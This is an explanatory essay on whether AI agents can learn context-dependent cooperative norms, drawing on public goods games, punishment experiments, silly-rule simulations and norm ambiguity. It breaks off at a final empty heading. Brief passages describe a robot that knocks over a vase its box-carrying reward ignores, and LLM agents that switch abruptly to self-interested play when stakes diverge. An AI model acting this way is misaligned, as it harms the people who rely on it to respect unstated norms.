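# Can AI agents learn context-dependent social norms of cooperation?

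## Cooperation problems, social norms and the agents that might learn them

Groups of people use unwritten rules, called social norms, to settle who contributes to a shared task, how much each person may take from a common stock, and what happens to someone who does less than their part. These norms differ from one workplace, family or country to the next. Artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, increasingly work alongside people and one another, and researchers have begun to ask whether these agents can learn the norms of a group they join. The question belongs to the field of Cooperative AI, which *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes as research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. One of the paper's opening examples is the self-driving car, which needs to know local driving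 conventions and judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.

### A cooperation problem in numbers

Norms of cooperation matter most in collective action problems, where everyone does better if all contribute, but each does better still by letting the others contribute. David Hume gave an early description of such a problem in the eighteenth century. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand probably cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

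Economists use the public goods game to study the problem. Four players each hold 10 tokens and decide, without seeing one another's choices, how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among all four, including anyone who put nothing in. If each player contributes either all 10 tokens or none, the payoffs are as follows.

| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
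|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

The group does best when all four players contribute, since each then gets 16 tokens instead of the 10 they would have if everyone withheld. But a player who withholds while the others contribute, called a free-rider, gets 22. Whatever the others do, a player earns 6 tokens more by withholding than by contributing (22 against 16, 18 against 12, and so on down to 10 against 4). This is because each token in the pot grows to 1.6 tokens, of which the contributor gets back only 0.4 and the other three share 1.2. Universal withholding is therefore an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour from which no single player gains by departing alone, even though all four would earn more if everyone contributed.

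The dilemma arises whenever the multiplier is larger than 1, so that the group gains from a contribution, and smaller than the number of players, so that the contributor loses by it. The other figures can vary. CORE Econ, a provider of open teaching materials in economics, describes a classroom version with 20 tokens per player, ten rounds in a fixed group and the same return of 0.4 per token. People who play the game in laboratories usually contribute something, but the amount varies a great deal. One reason is that they come to the game with ideas about what others will do and what others would think of them.

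### What makes a rule a social norm

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context. To count as a norm in a community, enough members must follow the instruction, and members must demand that others follow it too. In their coffee shop example, many customers put milk in their coffee but do not demand it of each other, so this is only a widespread preference. Customers also queue to order and do demand that of each other, so queueing is a norm. Both conditions come in degrees, and people sometimes keep demanding a behaviour even as fewer of them practise it.

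The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, reaches a similar pair by starting from individual motives. In her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population knows the rule, knows which type of situation it covers, and prefers to follow it under two conditions. A person must believe that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation must include the prospect of punishment or reward. What counts as "enough" varies from person to person.

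Suppose a player in the public goods game has a conditional preference for following a norm of contributing. If this player expects the other three to contribute, and believes that they expect the same in return, the player would rather contribute and finish with 16 tokens than free-ride and finish with 22. If the player expects the others to withhold, the player would rather keep the 10 tokens. When all four players have this preference, universal contribution becomes an equilibrium alongside universal withholding. Bicchieri's chapter describes this change as the transformation of a mixed-motive game, where interests partly conflict, into a coordination game, where each player mainly wants to match the others. The change lasts only while the expectations do, because a player who stops believing that the others will contribute goes back to the original game's payoffs.

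A norm can therefore exist even when nobody visibly follows it. *The Rules We Live By* cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers. They mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt, and they hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with. They hardly ever practised reciprocity, but their behaviour makes little sense unless they recognised a norm of reciprocity and were trying to avoid situations where it applied.

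Scholars disagree on whether the definition of a social norm should include punishment. Malle and colleagues leave it out because a community might uphold a norm without ever needing to punish anyone. Other philosophers, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises, treat accountability as the distinctive feature, meaning that a norm puts people in a position to praise and blame each other. Here, a social norm is a shared standard of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and respond to when it is broken. A sanction is any response that makes a behaviour more or less rewarding for whoever did it, from a frown to exclusion or praise. Including these responses in the definition is useful because an agent that cannot read minds has to learn what a group demands from outward signs, and sanctions are among the clearest.

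### Conventions, habits and laws

A convention is a regularity that everyone prefers to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on one side of the road. Like a social norm, it depends on expectations about others, but people are less tempted to break it. A driver who switches sides alone gains nothing and may die, whereas the free-rider in the public goods game gains 6 tokens. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, says that people's interests are in harmony in a convention and often in conflict where a social norm is needed. Once a convention is in place, self-interest is usually enough to keep it going.

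Habits do not depend on others, even when a whole population shares them. Most people brush their teeth in the morning and would keep doing so even if they learned that their neighbours had stopped.

Laws, like social norms, concern what others may demand, but a state sets them out explicitly, including whom they bind and what the penalties are. Social norms are usually unspoken, nobody can say when they began, and their penalties are informal, such as gossip, ridicule or loss of reputation. The same behaviour can belong to more than one of these categories. For example, keeping to one side of the road is a convention that most countries have also made law.

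Bicchieri also makes an admittedly debatable distinction between social and moral norms. A club member can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but other people's participation in an atrocity doesn't excuse joining in, because people's allegiance to a moral norm does not depend on what others do.

### The same task in different company

Cooperative norms can vary even within a single building. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes a diner in an unfamiliar cafeteria who looks at the other diners to work out whether people clear their own dishes or leave them for someone else. In a small office, the norm may also depend on the occasion and the person. Everyone washes their own cup on ordinary days, but after a birthday lunch two or three people wash everything, and the person whose birthday it is doesn't help. The staff would be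 irritated if a colleague of three years left a bowl in the sink, but embarrassed if a client visiting for an hour began scrubbing pans. In the office next door, a cleaner does all the washing-up, and washing one's own cup is a personal preference.

An agent that learned "wash up after meals" from all this would often be wrong. It would need to learn how the action depends on the group, its own role and the occasion. Malle and colleagues add the place, the time of day and whether people in particular roles are present. In preliminary research, they asked people which prescriptions apply in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms people mentioned applied to only one scene. Asking about one scene at a time may inflate that number somewhat, because people can word the same general rule differently for each scene. Even so, the figure suggests that a short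 list of universal instructions would be of limited use to an agent.

### Two kinds of artificial agent

Research on norm learning has used two rather different kinds of agent.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once by trial and error. Each agent has a policy, a rule for turning what it observes into an action, which usually starts out close to random. After each action the environment returns a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions with higher rewards more likely. Because all the agents change together, the best action for one of them may change during training. In a public goods game with tokens as the only reward, agents will tend to learn to withhold, because an agent gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributes. If the other players reliably fine a free-rider more than 6 tokens, contributing earns more tokens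 than withholding. The agents start without any knowledge of human customs, so anything they learn of a norm comes from their experience in training.

Language-model agents, by contrast, start with a model already trained on human writing. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing, much of which describes how people behave and how others judge them. In fine-tuning, they shape the model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of examples or on scores for its answers. The model can also learn in context, without any change to its parameters, by using information in its current input, such as a record of who was scolded for what. Once that record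 leaves the input, it no longer influences the model unless the surrounding program has saved it. This program also makes the model an agent by presenting the situation to it, prompting it for an action and carrying the action out.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested reinforcement learning and language models in the same simulated rooms. In these rooms, a newcomer runs errands among other characters. A newcomer is an agent that enters a group with existing norms and isn't told what they are. The reinforcement learner trained alone among scripted characters, so this was not full multi-agent training, but the contrast in method is still informative. They trained a fresh reinforcement learner for every norm, over a million steps. A language-model agent got 200 steps with its group, during which it wrote down a guess at the norm in plain words and revised it.

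According to Malle and colleagues, agents trained with reinforcement learning and most other methods of 2019 learned which action was best in a context but did not represent norms as such, so they could not report what they had learned or recognise that two norms conflicted. A language-model agent can at least write down its guess about a norm, although the statement may be mistaken and the agent may not act on it.

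### Four things "learning a norm" can mean

Whether AI agents can learn social norms depends on what is meant by learning, and the answer differs between four senses of the word.

An agent may know that a norm exists. For example, it can report that customers queue in coffee shops, or that guests in some homes take off their shoes. A language model can acquire this knowledge from text alone.

An AI agent may follow a norm when told what the norm is. To do this, it must also recognise the situations where the instruction applies and fit its own task around it. Malle and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which an agent complies with a norm only if it tries to follow the norm because others follow it and demand it. Most experiments measure only outward behaviour.

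An agent may have to discover a norm that its group has not stated, as a new employee at a care home does when nobody explains who may change the television channel. Li and colleagues tested how well one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, followed norms it had to discover compared with norms it was told. They made the norms arbitrary so that knowledge from pretraining would be of little help. The model finished its errands without a violation in 44.0% of test episodes when it had to work out the norm, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. This suggests that the model could mostly do what the group required and that its main difficulty was finding out what that was. Each norm stayed fixed throughout an episode, whereas a real group may change its norms, so that its members have to keep adapting.

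Finally, an agent may help to enforce a norm by objecting when someone else breaks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), humans tend from an early age to identify, adopt and enforce the norms of their communities. Li and colleagues also include sanctioning in normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust one's own behaviour. Their newcomer, however, can only move in four directions or wait, so even a perfect score in NormGym cannot show whether an agent would speak up. Enforcement also differs from the other three senses in who benefits. An agent that discovers and follows a norm avoids sanctions itself, while one that rebukes a free-rider has to endure the quarrel and shares the benefit with everyone. This is clearest in third-party punishment, where the punisher was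 not the one harmed.

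## Why a cooperative norm lasts only while others uphold it

Bicchieri's account relies on players who want to follow a norm as long as they expect others to. But some players in a public goods game care only about their own tokens. Enforcement can make contributing worthwhile even for them, but only if enough other players help enforce the norm.

### One rule at two levels of enforcement

In the four-player game described above, a player gains 6 tokens by withholding. If each of the other three players independently fines a free-rider 4 tokens with probability p, the expected fine is 3 × 4 × p, or 12p tokens. A player therefore earns more on average by contributing when 12p exceeds 6, or when p is above 0.5.

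If the other three contribute, a contributor ends with 16 tokens. At p = 0.6, a free-rider ends with 22 − 7.2 = 14.8 tokens on average, less than a contributor. At p = 0.4, a free-rider ends with 22 − 4.8 = 17.2 on average, more than a contributor. A self-interested player therefore has reason to follow the same rule at p = 0.6 but not at p = 0.4.

An agent that has learned the wording therefore still needs to estimate p, which measures how willing the other players currently are to impose fines. Breaking the rule once to test it gives only weak evidence of p, because the result can mislead the agent. At p = 0.6, there is a 35% chance that no more than one player imposes a fine, in which case free-riding is profitable. At p = 0.4, there is a 35% chance that two or three players impose fines, in which case the free-rider loses.

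Players' willingness to fine free-riders may also depend on who else is contributing. If only contributors fine free-riders, the expected fine falls with each player who stops contributing.

| Other players who contribute | Expected fine at p = 0.6 | Expected fine at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of these figures is larger than the 6 tokens a player gains by withholding. At p = 0.6, a player does better by contributing if all three others contribute, but worse if even one of them withholds. Universal contribution and universal withholding are both equilibria, so the players face a coordination problem. Bicchieri attributes this kind of change to conditional preferences, but here the fines cause it. At p = 0.4, universal withholding is the only equilibrium.

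### How a group without police can enforce a rule

The calculation assumes the fines exist. In *What is Law?* (2011), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast try to explain where enforcement comes from. They study law, which by their definition has content that an identifiable body deliberately chose. But their explanation doesn't rely on courts or police, so much of it also applies to unwritten norms.

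In their model, two buyers regularly buy from the same seller and pay in advance. The seller sometimes has a chance to save money by delivering badly. Suppose the price is 10, a proper delivery costs the seller 6, and a bad one costs nothing. Over two periods, the seller earns 16 by serving both buyers properly. Cheating one buyer in the first period earns 18 if only that buyer stays away in the second, but 14 if both do, so cheating is profitable only if the other buyer keeps buying.

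To boycott together, the buyers need a classification scheme, a shared sorting of actions into permitted and punishable. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as a bad delivery, which the other cannot predict, so if they acted on these views they would often boycott at different times. By following a public and stable scheme, they reach the same judgment. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that a scheme might come from a merchants' guild, for example, or from a village's customs as its elders state them. An unwritten norm may have no such authority behind it, in which case members have to work out the scheme from what others tolerate and condemn.

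The buyers then enforce the scheme themselves. When the seller cheats buyer A, buyer B also stays away, although B has lost nothing. This is third-party punishment, and it is decentralised because each buyer decides separately whether to join in. The seller delivers properly because it expects both buyers to stay away otherwise. When enforcement works well, there is little to punish, so a newcomer to the group might see plenty of good behaviour and hardly any sanctions.

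B still needs a reason to join the boycott, because boycotting means giving up a purchase that is worth making on average. Hadfield and Weingast argue that B boycotts to signal to A that the scheme still serves B's interests. If B kept buying, A would conclude that the scheme no longer served B and would stop boycotting too, and the seller could go back to cheating both of them. Giving up one purchase to keep this protection in later periods is worthwhile only if B cares enough about the future and the scheme condemns enough of what B wants to prevent. In a later review, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue more generally that a group has to give its members a reason to punish and also coordinate what they punish.

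The signalling argument is most convincing with two buyers, because the boycott fails if either is absent. In a group of fifty, one person who doesn't punish will seldom make a difference, so each is tempted to leave the punishing to others. The argument also implies that a stable scheme can be unfair, as Hadfield and Weingast point out. If two elite buyers can deter the seller by themselves, the scheme can ignore wrongs done to a third buyer who is a peasant. A norm's survival shows that it serves the people whose enforcement it depends on, who may not be the whole group.

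### Why anyone pays to punish

Punishing is itself a contribution to a public good, because everyone shares the benefit. *When Punishment Pays* calls people who leave punishment to others "second-order" free-riders, and describes the standard worry that they will do better than punishers until punishment, and then cooperation, dies out. In the four-player game, suppose that imposing a fine costs a player 1 token and that the players will never meet again. The punisher then loses 1 token and gains nothing in return. If every player declines to punish for this reason, p falls to zero.

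People may have a taste for punishing wrongdoers. They get angry and will pay to punish, even when the wrongdoer is a stranger and the game is in its last round.

Another explanation for why people punish free-riders is that punishing is itself a norm, so anyone who lets a free-rider off can expect criticism. Hadfield and Weingast reject strategies of this kind because it is hard to say why anyone would punish those who fail to punish non-punishers, unless everyone was already doing it. A defender could reply that each step takes less effort than the last, since few people need reminding once most are punishing.

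Their own signalling explanation depends on people seeing the punishment and interacting again later, so it predicts less punishment when nobody is watching or the group is about to break up. It doesn't require anger or a norm about punishing.

These motives may well operate together in people, but for artificial agents it matters which one leads them to punish. An agent trained only to maximise its own reward has no taste for punishing unless its developers build one in. It could still learn to punish as a signal if others respond to its actions and its training gives enough weight to later rewards. Lahno (2016) argues in *Norms as Equilibria* that a pure rational-choice theory cannot fully explain the motivating power of norms. If so, an agent driven by incentives alone might behave like a norm-follower only while those incentives last.

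### Contributions with and without punishment

Human experiments support the idea that many people cooperate only if others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) had 44 students in Zurich play a four-person public goods game, with 20 tokens each and the usual return of 0.4 per token. The students filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A random draw put one student's table into effect in each group, so their answers could cost them real money. They played the game only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

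Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more others gave. About 30% entered zero whatever the others gave. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The conditional cooperators tended to favour themselves, and only about 12% of their entries exceeded what the others gave. Herrmann and Thöni later found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia but a different mix among the rest, according to FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, a record of attempts to replicate the study.

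Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this mixture explains why contributions usually decline when groups play repeatedly. For example, a group might have one free-rider, who gives nothing, and three players who each match the average of the other members' contributions in the previous round. If these three players start at 10 tokens, they give about 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and 3.0 in the fourth. They give less because the free-rider keeps lowering the average they match, not because they have become more selfish.

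Punishment can stop cooperation from declining. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had groups play ten rounds without punishment and ten in which players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Some groups stayed together, while others changed members after every round. By the last round without punishment, 53% of players in the fixed groups and 75% in the changing groups contributed nothing. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of players in the fixed groups contributed everything they had. Players punished free-riders more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard, even when punishing brought the punishers no material benefit. This fits a taste for punishing better than an attempt to protect their own future interests by sending a signal.

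*Costly Punishment* reports experiments in 15 diverse populations. People in all of them were willing to pay to punish others, but how much they punished varied substantially between populations.

Punishment can raise contributions and still leave a group worse off, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions. In the first wave of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered groups' earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody does. The drop in earnings was smaller in a second wave, from 0.72 to 0.68, and may have been due to chance. The effect also varied widely between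 settings. In the second wave, punishment cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether players could talk to each other by chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to punish. This would fit Hadfield and Weingast's emphasis on a shared scheme, but the experiment did not test this explanation. They also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to forecast the results of new games from a description of the rules and the group's earnings without punishment. None did as well as a fairly simple statistical model. A newcomer, whether a person or an AI agent, would probably be unwise to judge how well a group's enforcement works from a description alone.

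The game in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) had a threshold much like the one calculated above. Ten students could each put up to 50 cents into a pot that the experimenters doubled and shared out. A lone free-rider earned 40 cents more than they would have by contributing. Each player who chose to punish took 10 cents from every free-rider, so it took four punishers to cancel the gain. A new group took over at each session and either received written advice from the previous group or included some of its members.

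When punishing cost 1 cent, it first declined in all four series of groups and then recovered. In the last three groups of each series, an average of 4.2 players punished, almost exactly the number needed. The average was 8.2 when punishing was free, 1.0 when it cost 2 cents and 2.6 when it cost 5 cents. One experienced player urging newcomers to punish had no effect, but two raised the newcomers' rate of punishing from 14% to 38%. There were only a few series at each price, all with students at one university, so the close match with the number needed may be partly luck. The strong effect of price also seems at odds with Alsobay and colleagues' finding that the cost and force of punishment hardly helped to predict a group's earnings. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and Baum and Richerson's punishers could deter a free-rider only by acting together.

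### Punishment outside the laboratory

Experimenters let players pay a set price to punish others, but the philosopher Francesco Guala doubts that cooperation in ordinary life relies on anything similar. *Reciprocity, weak or strong?* (Guala, 2012) argues that there is no evidence that the small egalitarian societies studied by anthropologists enforce cooperation through costly punishment. In the historical cases he cites, institutions coordinated punishment and made it less burdensome. *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment* (Casari, 2012) replies that these claims need qualifying and that field evidence is not straightforward to interpret. In *Strong reciprocity is real* (Guala, 2012), his response to critics, Guala accepts that people have the motives seen in the laboratory. But he argues that nobody has shown that uncoordinated punishment driven by those motives sustains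 cooperation outside the laboratory.

Guala's criticism weakens the case for enforcement by individuals who act alone and at great personal sacrifice. It doesn't rule out coordinated sanctions that demand little of each person, such as mockery, gossip or declining to work with someone. These also fit Hadfield and Weingast's account, in which the punishment is a joint boycott. An agent trying to learn a real group's norms should therefore expect most of its evidence to come from mild sanctions that are easy to miss.

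### Rules that show whether enforcement still works

If a cooperative norm depends on others' willingness to punish violations, members need a way to track that willingness. Serious violations may be too rare for members to learn much from them, and too harmful to wait for. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) proposes that members can get this information from silly rules, which are enforced rules whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a dress code.

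One example comes from ethnographers who lived with the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, although a cold arrow flies just as well. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. When one man made much longer arrows with bright feathers, the others mocked him. This mockery is the best evidence that the practices are rules and not just habits. The rules are "silly" only in their material effects, and they mean a great deal to the Awá.

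Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members, each permanently a punisher or a non-punisher. In every interaction, one member is a potential victim, another is a bystander, and an outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim gets 0 either way. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signaling that they are punishers. Any member can leave for good and receive 0 from then on, so, ignoring that small loss, staying is better than leaving when more than half of the members are punishers.

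Members do not know the share of punishers, so they estimate it from the bystanders they meet. Silly rules add interactions without replacing important ones. If 90% of interactions concern silly rules, a member observes ten bystanders for each important interaction, and in nine of those ten interactions has nothing at stake as a victim.

The extra observations matter most when members are unsure. In a settled group, each member begins as if it had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, so it estimates the share of punishers at 0.6. Meeting one more non-punisher lowers this estimate only to 30/51, or 0.59. To simulate a loss of confidence, the researchers replaced those counts with 1.2 and 0.8. The estimate still starts at 0.6, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 1.2/3, or 0.4, which is below the break-even point. Members can then abandon a healthy group after one or two unlucky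 encounters.

When signalling reduced members' payoffs only slightly, silly rules protected groups against this mistake. The true share of punishers was still 0.6, and about 75% of the groups with 90% silly interactions survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members remaining. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share was 0.4, so that members would do better to leave, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. In both cases, many silly rules helped members find out more quickly which kind of group they were in.

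### When silly rules cost more than they tell

In the same simulations, silly rules could harm settled groups whose members already had a good estimate. With more of these rules, members were more likely to leave and the group was more likely to collapse, because punishers kept using up resources to get information they did not need.

The limit can be calculated roughly. A member is the victim half of the time, so with a punisher share of 0.6, an important interaction is worth half of (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.1, on average. If showing oneself to be a punisher lowers a member's payoff by 0.02 each time, five interactions use up that gain. Punishers then lose by staying once more than four in five interactions concern silly rules. If it lowered the payoff by only 0.0005, using up the gain from one important interaction would take 200 interactions.

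The model also leaves out the burden of obeying. In the model, the people who keep or break the rules are outside the group, so the hours an Awá man spends on arrows he will never shoot would not count against the rule. A silly rule that takes up much of people's time, or falls mainly on a few of them, could easily be a greater burden than the simulations suggest. The rule would be even less valuable if people could get information more easily, such as through gossip about who objected to what.

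Most importantly, the argument assumes that someone who enforces one rule enforces them all. In the model, a punisher punishes every violation, so a bystander's reaction to the wrong feathers is as informative as a reaction to theft. People are less consistent. A neighbourhood may be strict about hedges but ignore unpaid dues, and newcomers who saw the silly rule enforced would then wrongly expect the important one to be enforced too.

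Artificial agents could also break this link. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want AI systems to tell silly rules from important ones, partly so that an agent that cannot obey every rule breaks the silly ones first. They leave open what would happen if many artificial agents joined a human group and ignored its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway. Their model suggests that the harm could go beyond a loss of information. Suppose an agent always objects to free-riding but never to a breach of the dress code. A member who assumes that bystanders are consistent would count it as a non-punisher after seeing it ignore a dress code breach, and in a group that has lost confidence, one such observation lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4. People could then give up on the norm against free-riding, even though the agent would have defended it.

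## Why observed behaviour leaves a norm ambiguous

Even when a group reliably enforces its norms, a newcomer often can't work out what they are just by watching people follow them. Several rules may fit everything the newcomer has seen, and a rule may apply only to certain people or occasions. Some cases may have no answer yet because nobody foresaw them, and members may disagree about others. Further observation can resolve the first two problems but helps less with the last two, because in those cases the group has no single rule to find.

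### Four rules that fit the same catch

Suppose a village has eight households, four of which own a boat. On a good day, each fisher catches 12 fish and gives 6 to the households without boats. A newcomer could explain this with at least four rules. The fishers may give away half of their catch. They may keep the 6 fish a household needs and give away the rest. They may give as many fish as most other fishers give. Or they may give enough that all eight households end up with the same number.

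The table shows how many fish one fisher would give under each rule if the other three each catch 12.

| Rule | Good day, catches 12 | Ill, catches 4 | Lucky, catches 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give half | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Give the surplus | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Match the others | 6 | 4, and still owes 2 | 6 |
| Equalise | 6 | 0, and receives 1 | 13 |

The newcomer would learn no more from a hundred good days than from one. A learner could give each rule a probability and update it after every catch (Bayesian inference), but the probabilities would not change while all four rules predict the same 6 fish. When one fisher is ill, the rules predict different behaviour, but mainly for the ill fisher. The three healthy fishers would still give 6 each under every rule except "equalise", under which they would give 7. If the ill fisher caught nothing, "give half" and "give the surplus" would again predict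 the same amount.

An agent that had settled on "match the others" would therefore fit in well until a sick neighbour was 2 fish short and the agent criticised them for it.

The behaviour of artificial agents can be just as ambiguous. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes games between language-model agents that valued the outcome differently. When the gap was small, the agents acted symmetrically, even though one could have gained by acting differently. When the gap was large, they switched abruptly to self-interested play. Someone who had watched only the games with small gaps would probably have concluded that the agents followed a norm of equal treatment.

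### Which people and occasions a rule covers

A newcomer who has the right rule may still apply it too widely. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Railton. Martha stays overnight with Kim, a college friend. In the morning she helps herself to food from Kim's refrigerator, but she doesn't read the diaries on the bedroom shelf. Someone who saw only the breakfast might conclude that guests may use whatever they find.

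If Martha had been stuck in Tokyo instead, where a former exchange student named Kisho lives, she would not have known whether calling unexpectedly was polite or whether not calling was a slight.

Leibo and colleagues divide the relevant context into the situation, the person's identity and role, and the surrounding culture. In their theory, people mostly decide what to do by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They use a language model to represent this process. The person observes a scene, recalls related memories, and answers the three questions in turn, with each answer added to the input for the next. The person then does whatever the language model predicts would come next.

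*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how norms can differ in scope. Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana, so she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana instead. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect, but that memory would come to mind on many more occasions. Someone who saw Alice choose the banana once could not tell whether she was doing Bob a favour or obeying a general ban.

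The 2024 paper also gives a test of whether a behaviour is conventional in a given context. Suppose a person's memories of that context were edited so that everyone who said "hello" said "duck duck duck" instead. If the greeting is a convention, the person would start saying it too, and editing more memories would make this more likely. In this theory, a norm is a behaviour that a whole society, strangers included, encourages through a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval. Smaller groups have their own versions. For example, one author's childhood family expected everyone to wash their hands whenever they came home. A visitor who saw a child scolded for forgetting could not tell whether the rule was specific to the family or shared across the country.

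The theory separates explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People agree on when somebody has broken an implicit norm but cannot say precisely what it is, so asking a member would only sometimes resolve the ambiguity.

Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions, provided they recognise the sanctions and their predictions are already close to the group's. Much depends on the second condition. Martha has no precedents to draw on, so she can ask herself all three questions about Kisho and still get no answer. The theory explains well why people find norms easy at home and hard abroad, but it gives little guidance on which features of an unfamiliar scene matter. Leibo and colleagues consider it simpler than theories like Hadfield and Weingast's because the modeller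 doesn't have to assign payoffs. That is true, but they make a large assumption in supposing that the predictor has already absorbed a whole culture.

### Cases nobody foresaw

If no fisher had ever fallen ill during the season, the villagers themselves might not know what a sick fisher owes, and the newcomer could watch for years without learning that part of the rule.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that instructions to AI agents have gaps of this kind for the same reasons that contracts between people do. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can foresee all the circumstances, and describing even the foreseeable ones may take more effort than it is worth. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.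 The parties leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later and plan to settle the matter then. A reward function, the formula that determines a reinforcement learner's reward, is incomplete in the same way. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, whose developers cannot specify the right reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt.

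People manage with incomplete contracts because norms outside the contract fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, since the reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract also covers only boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it would bring blame, and perhaps a bill or a bad reputation. The worker's contract therefore has an implied term about vases.

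Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing all of a community's norms into a robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract. A robot moving boxes might break a vase, for example. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, perhaps nobody will care about the vase. But if the patients hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would anger the gods, they may care very much. So the norms that fill gaps in the robot's instructions have gaps too. On this view, a robot needs to be able to predict what a community would condemn, and in hard cases even people cannot do that and turn to courts or similar institutions.

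Leibo and colleagues think that language models have removed much of this difficulty. An older worry was that a cleaning robot would throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because its designers could not spell out common sense. A language model can already infer that the phone probably belongs to someone. This is a good reply for cases on which nearly everyone agrees, but it is weaker for arbitrary local rules, which GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to discover in NormGym. It also offers little help where the community has not agreed on a norm.

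### When members disagree about what is fair

The villagers may instead hold firm but conflicting views about the sick fisher. Some may think everyone should give half of their catch, whatever its size, and others that everyone should end up with the same amount. Both groups could defend their rule as fair. Leibo and colleagues make the same point about two people dividing a cake, who could cut it down the middle, let one cut and the other choose, give more to whoever deserves more, or give less to whoever is on a diet.

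Listening to the members can make such a disagreement look worse than it is. Leibo and colleagues imagine a person who belongs to four groups. Two of the groups rank three possible actions in one order, and the other two rank them in reverse, so all four put the same action second. In ordinary conversation, members mention only their first choice, so the person hears two opposite recommendations and never learns of the compromise. In the village, the compromise might be "give the surplus", which a newcomer would not consider if nobody proposed it.

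Developers can build this kind of disagreement into AI agents by choosing different principles of fairness for them. The agents in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) follow a single principle, taken from the philosopher John Rawls. In a simulated harvest, they learned more cooperative norms than the comparison agents did. For example, they threw berries to a neighbour who was doing badly when they were in good health themselves. But these agents all followed the same principle, and an agent from another developer might follow a different one.

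### Two fair agents that both get nothing

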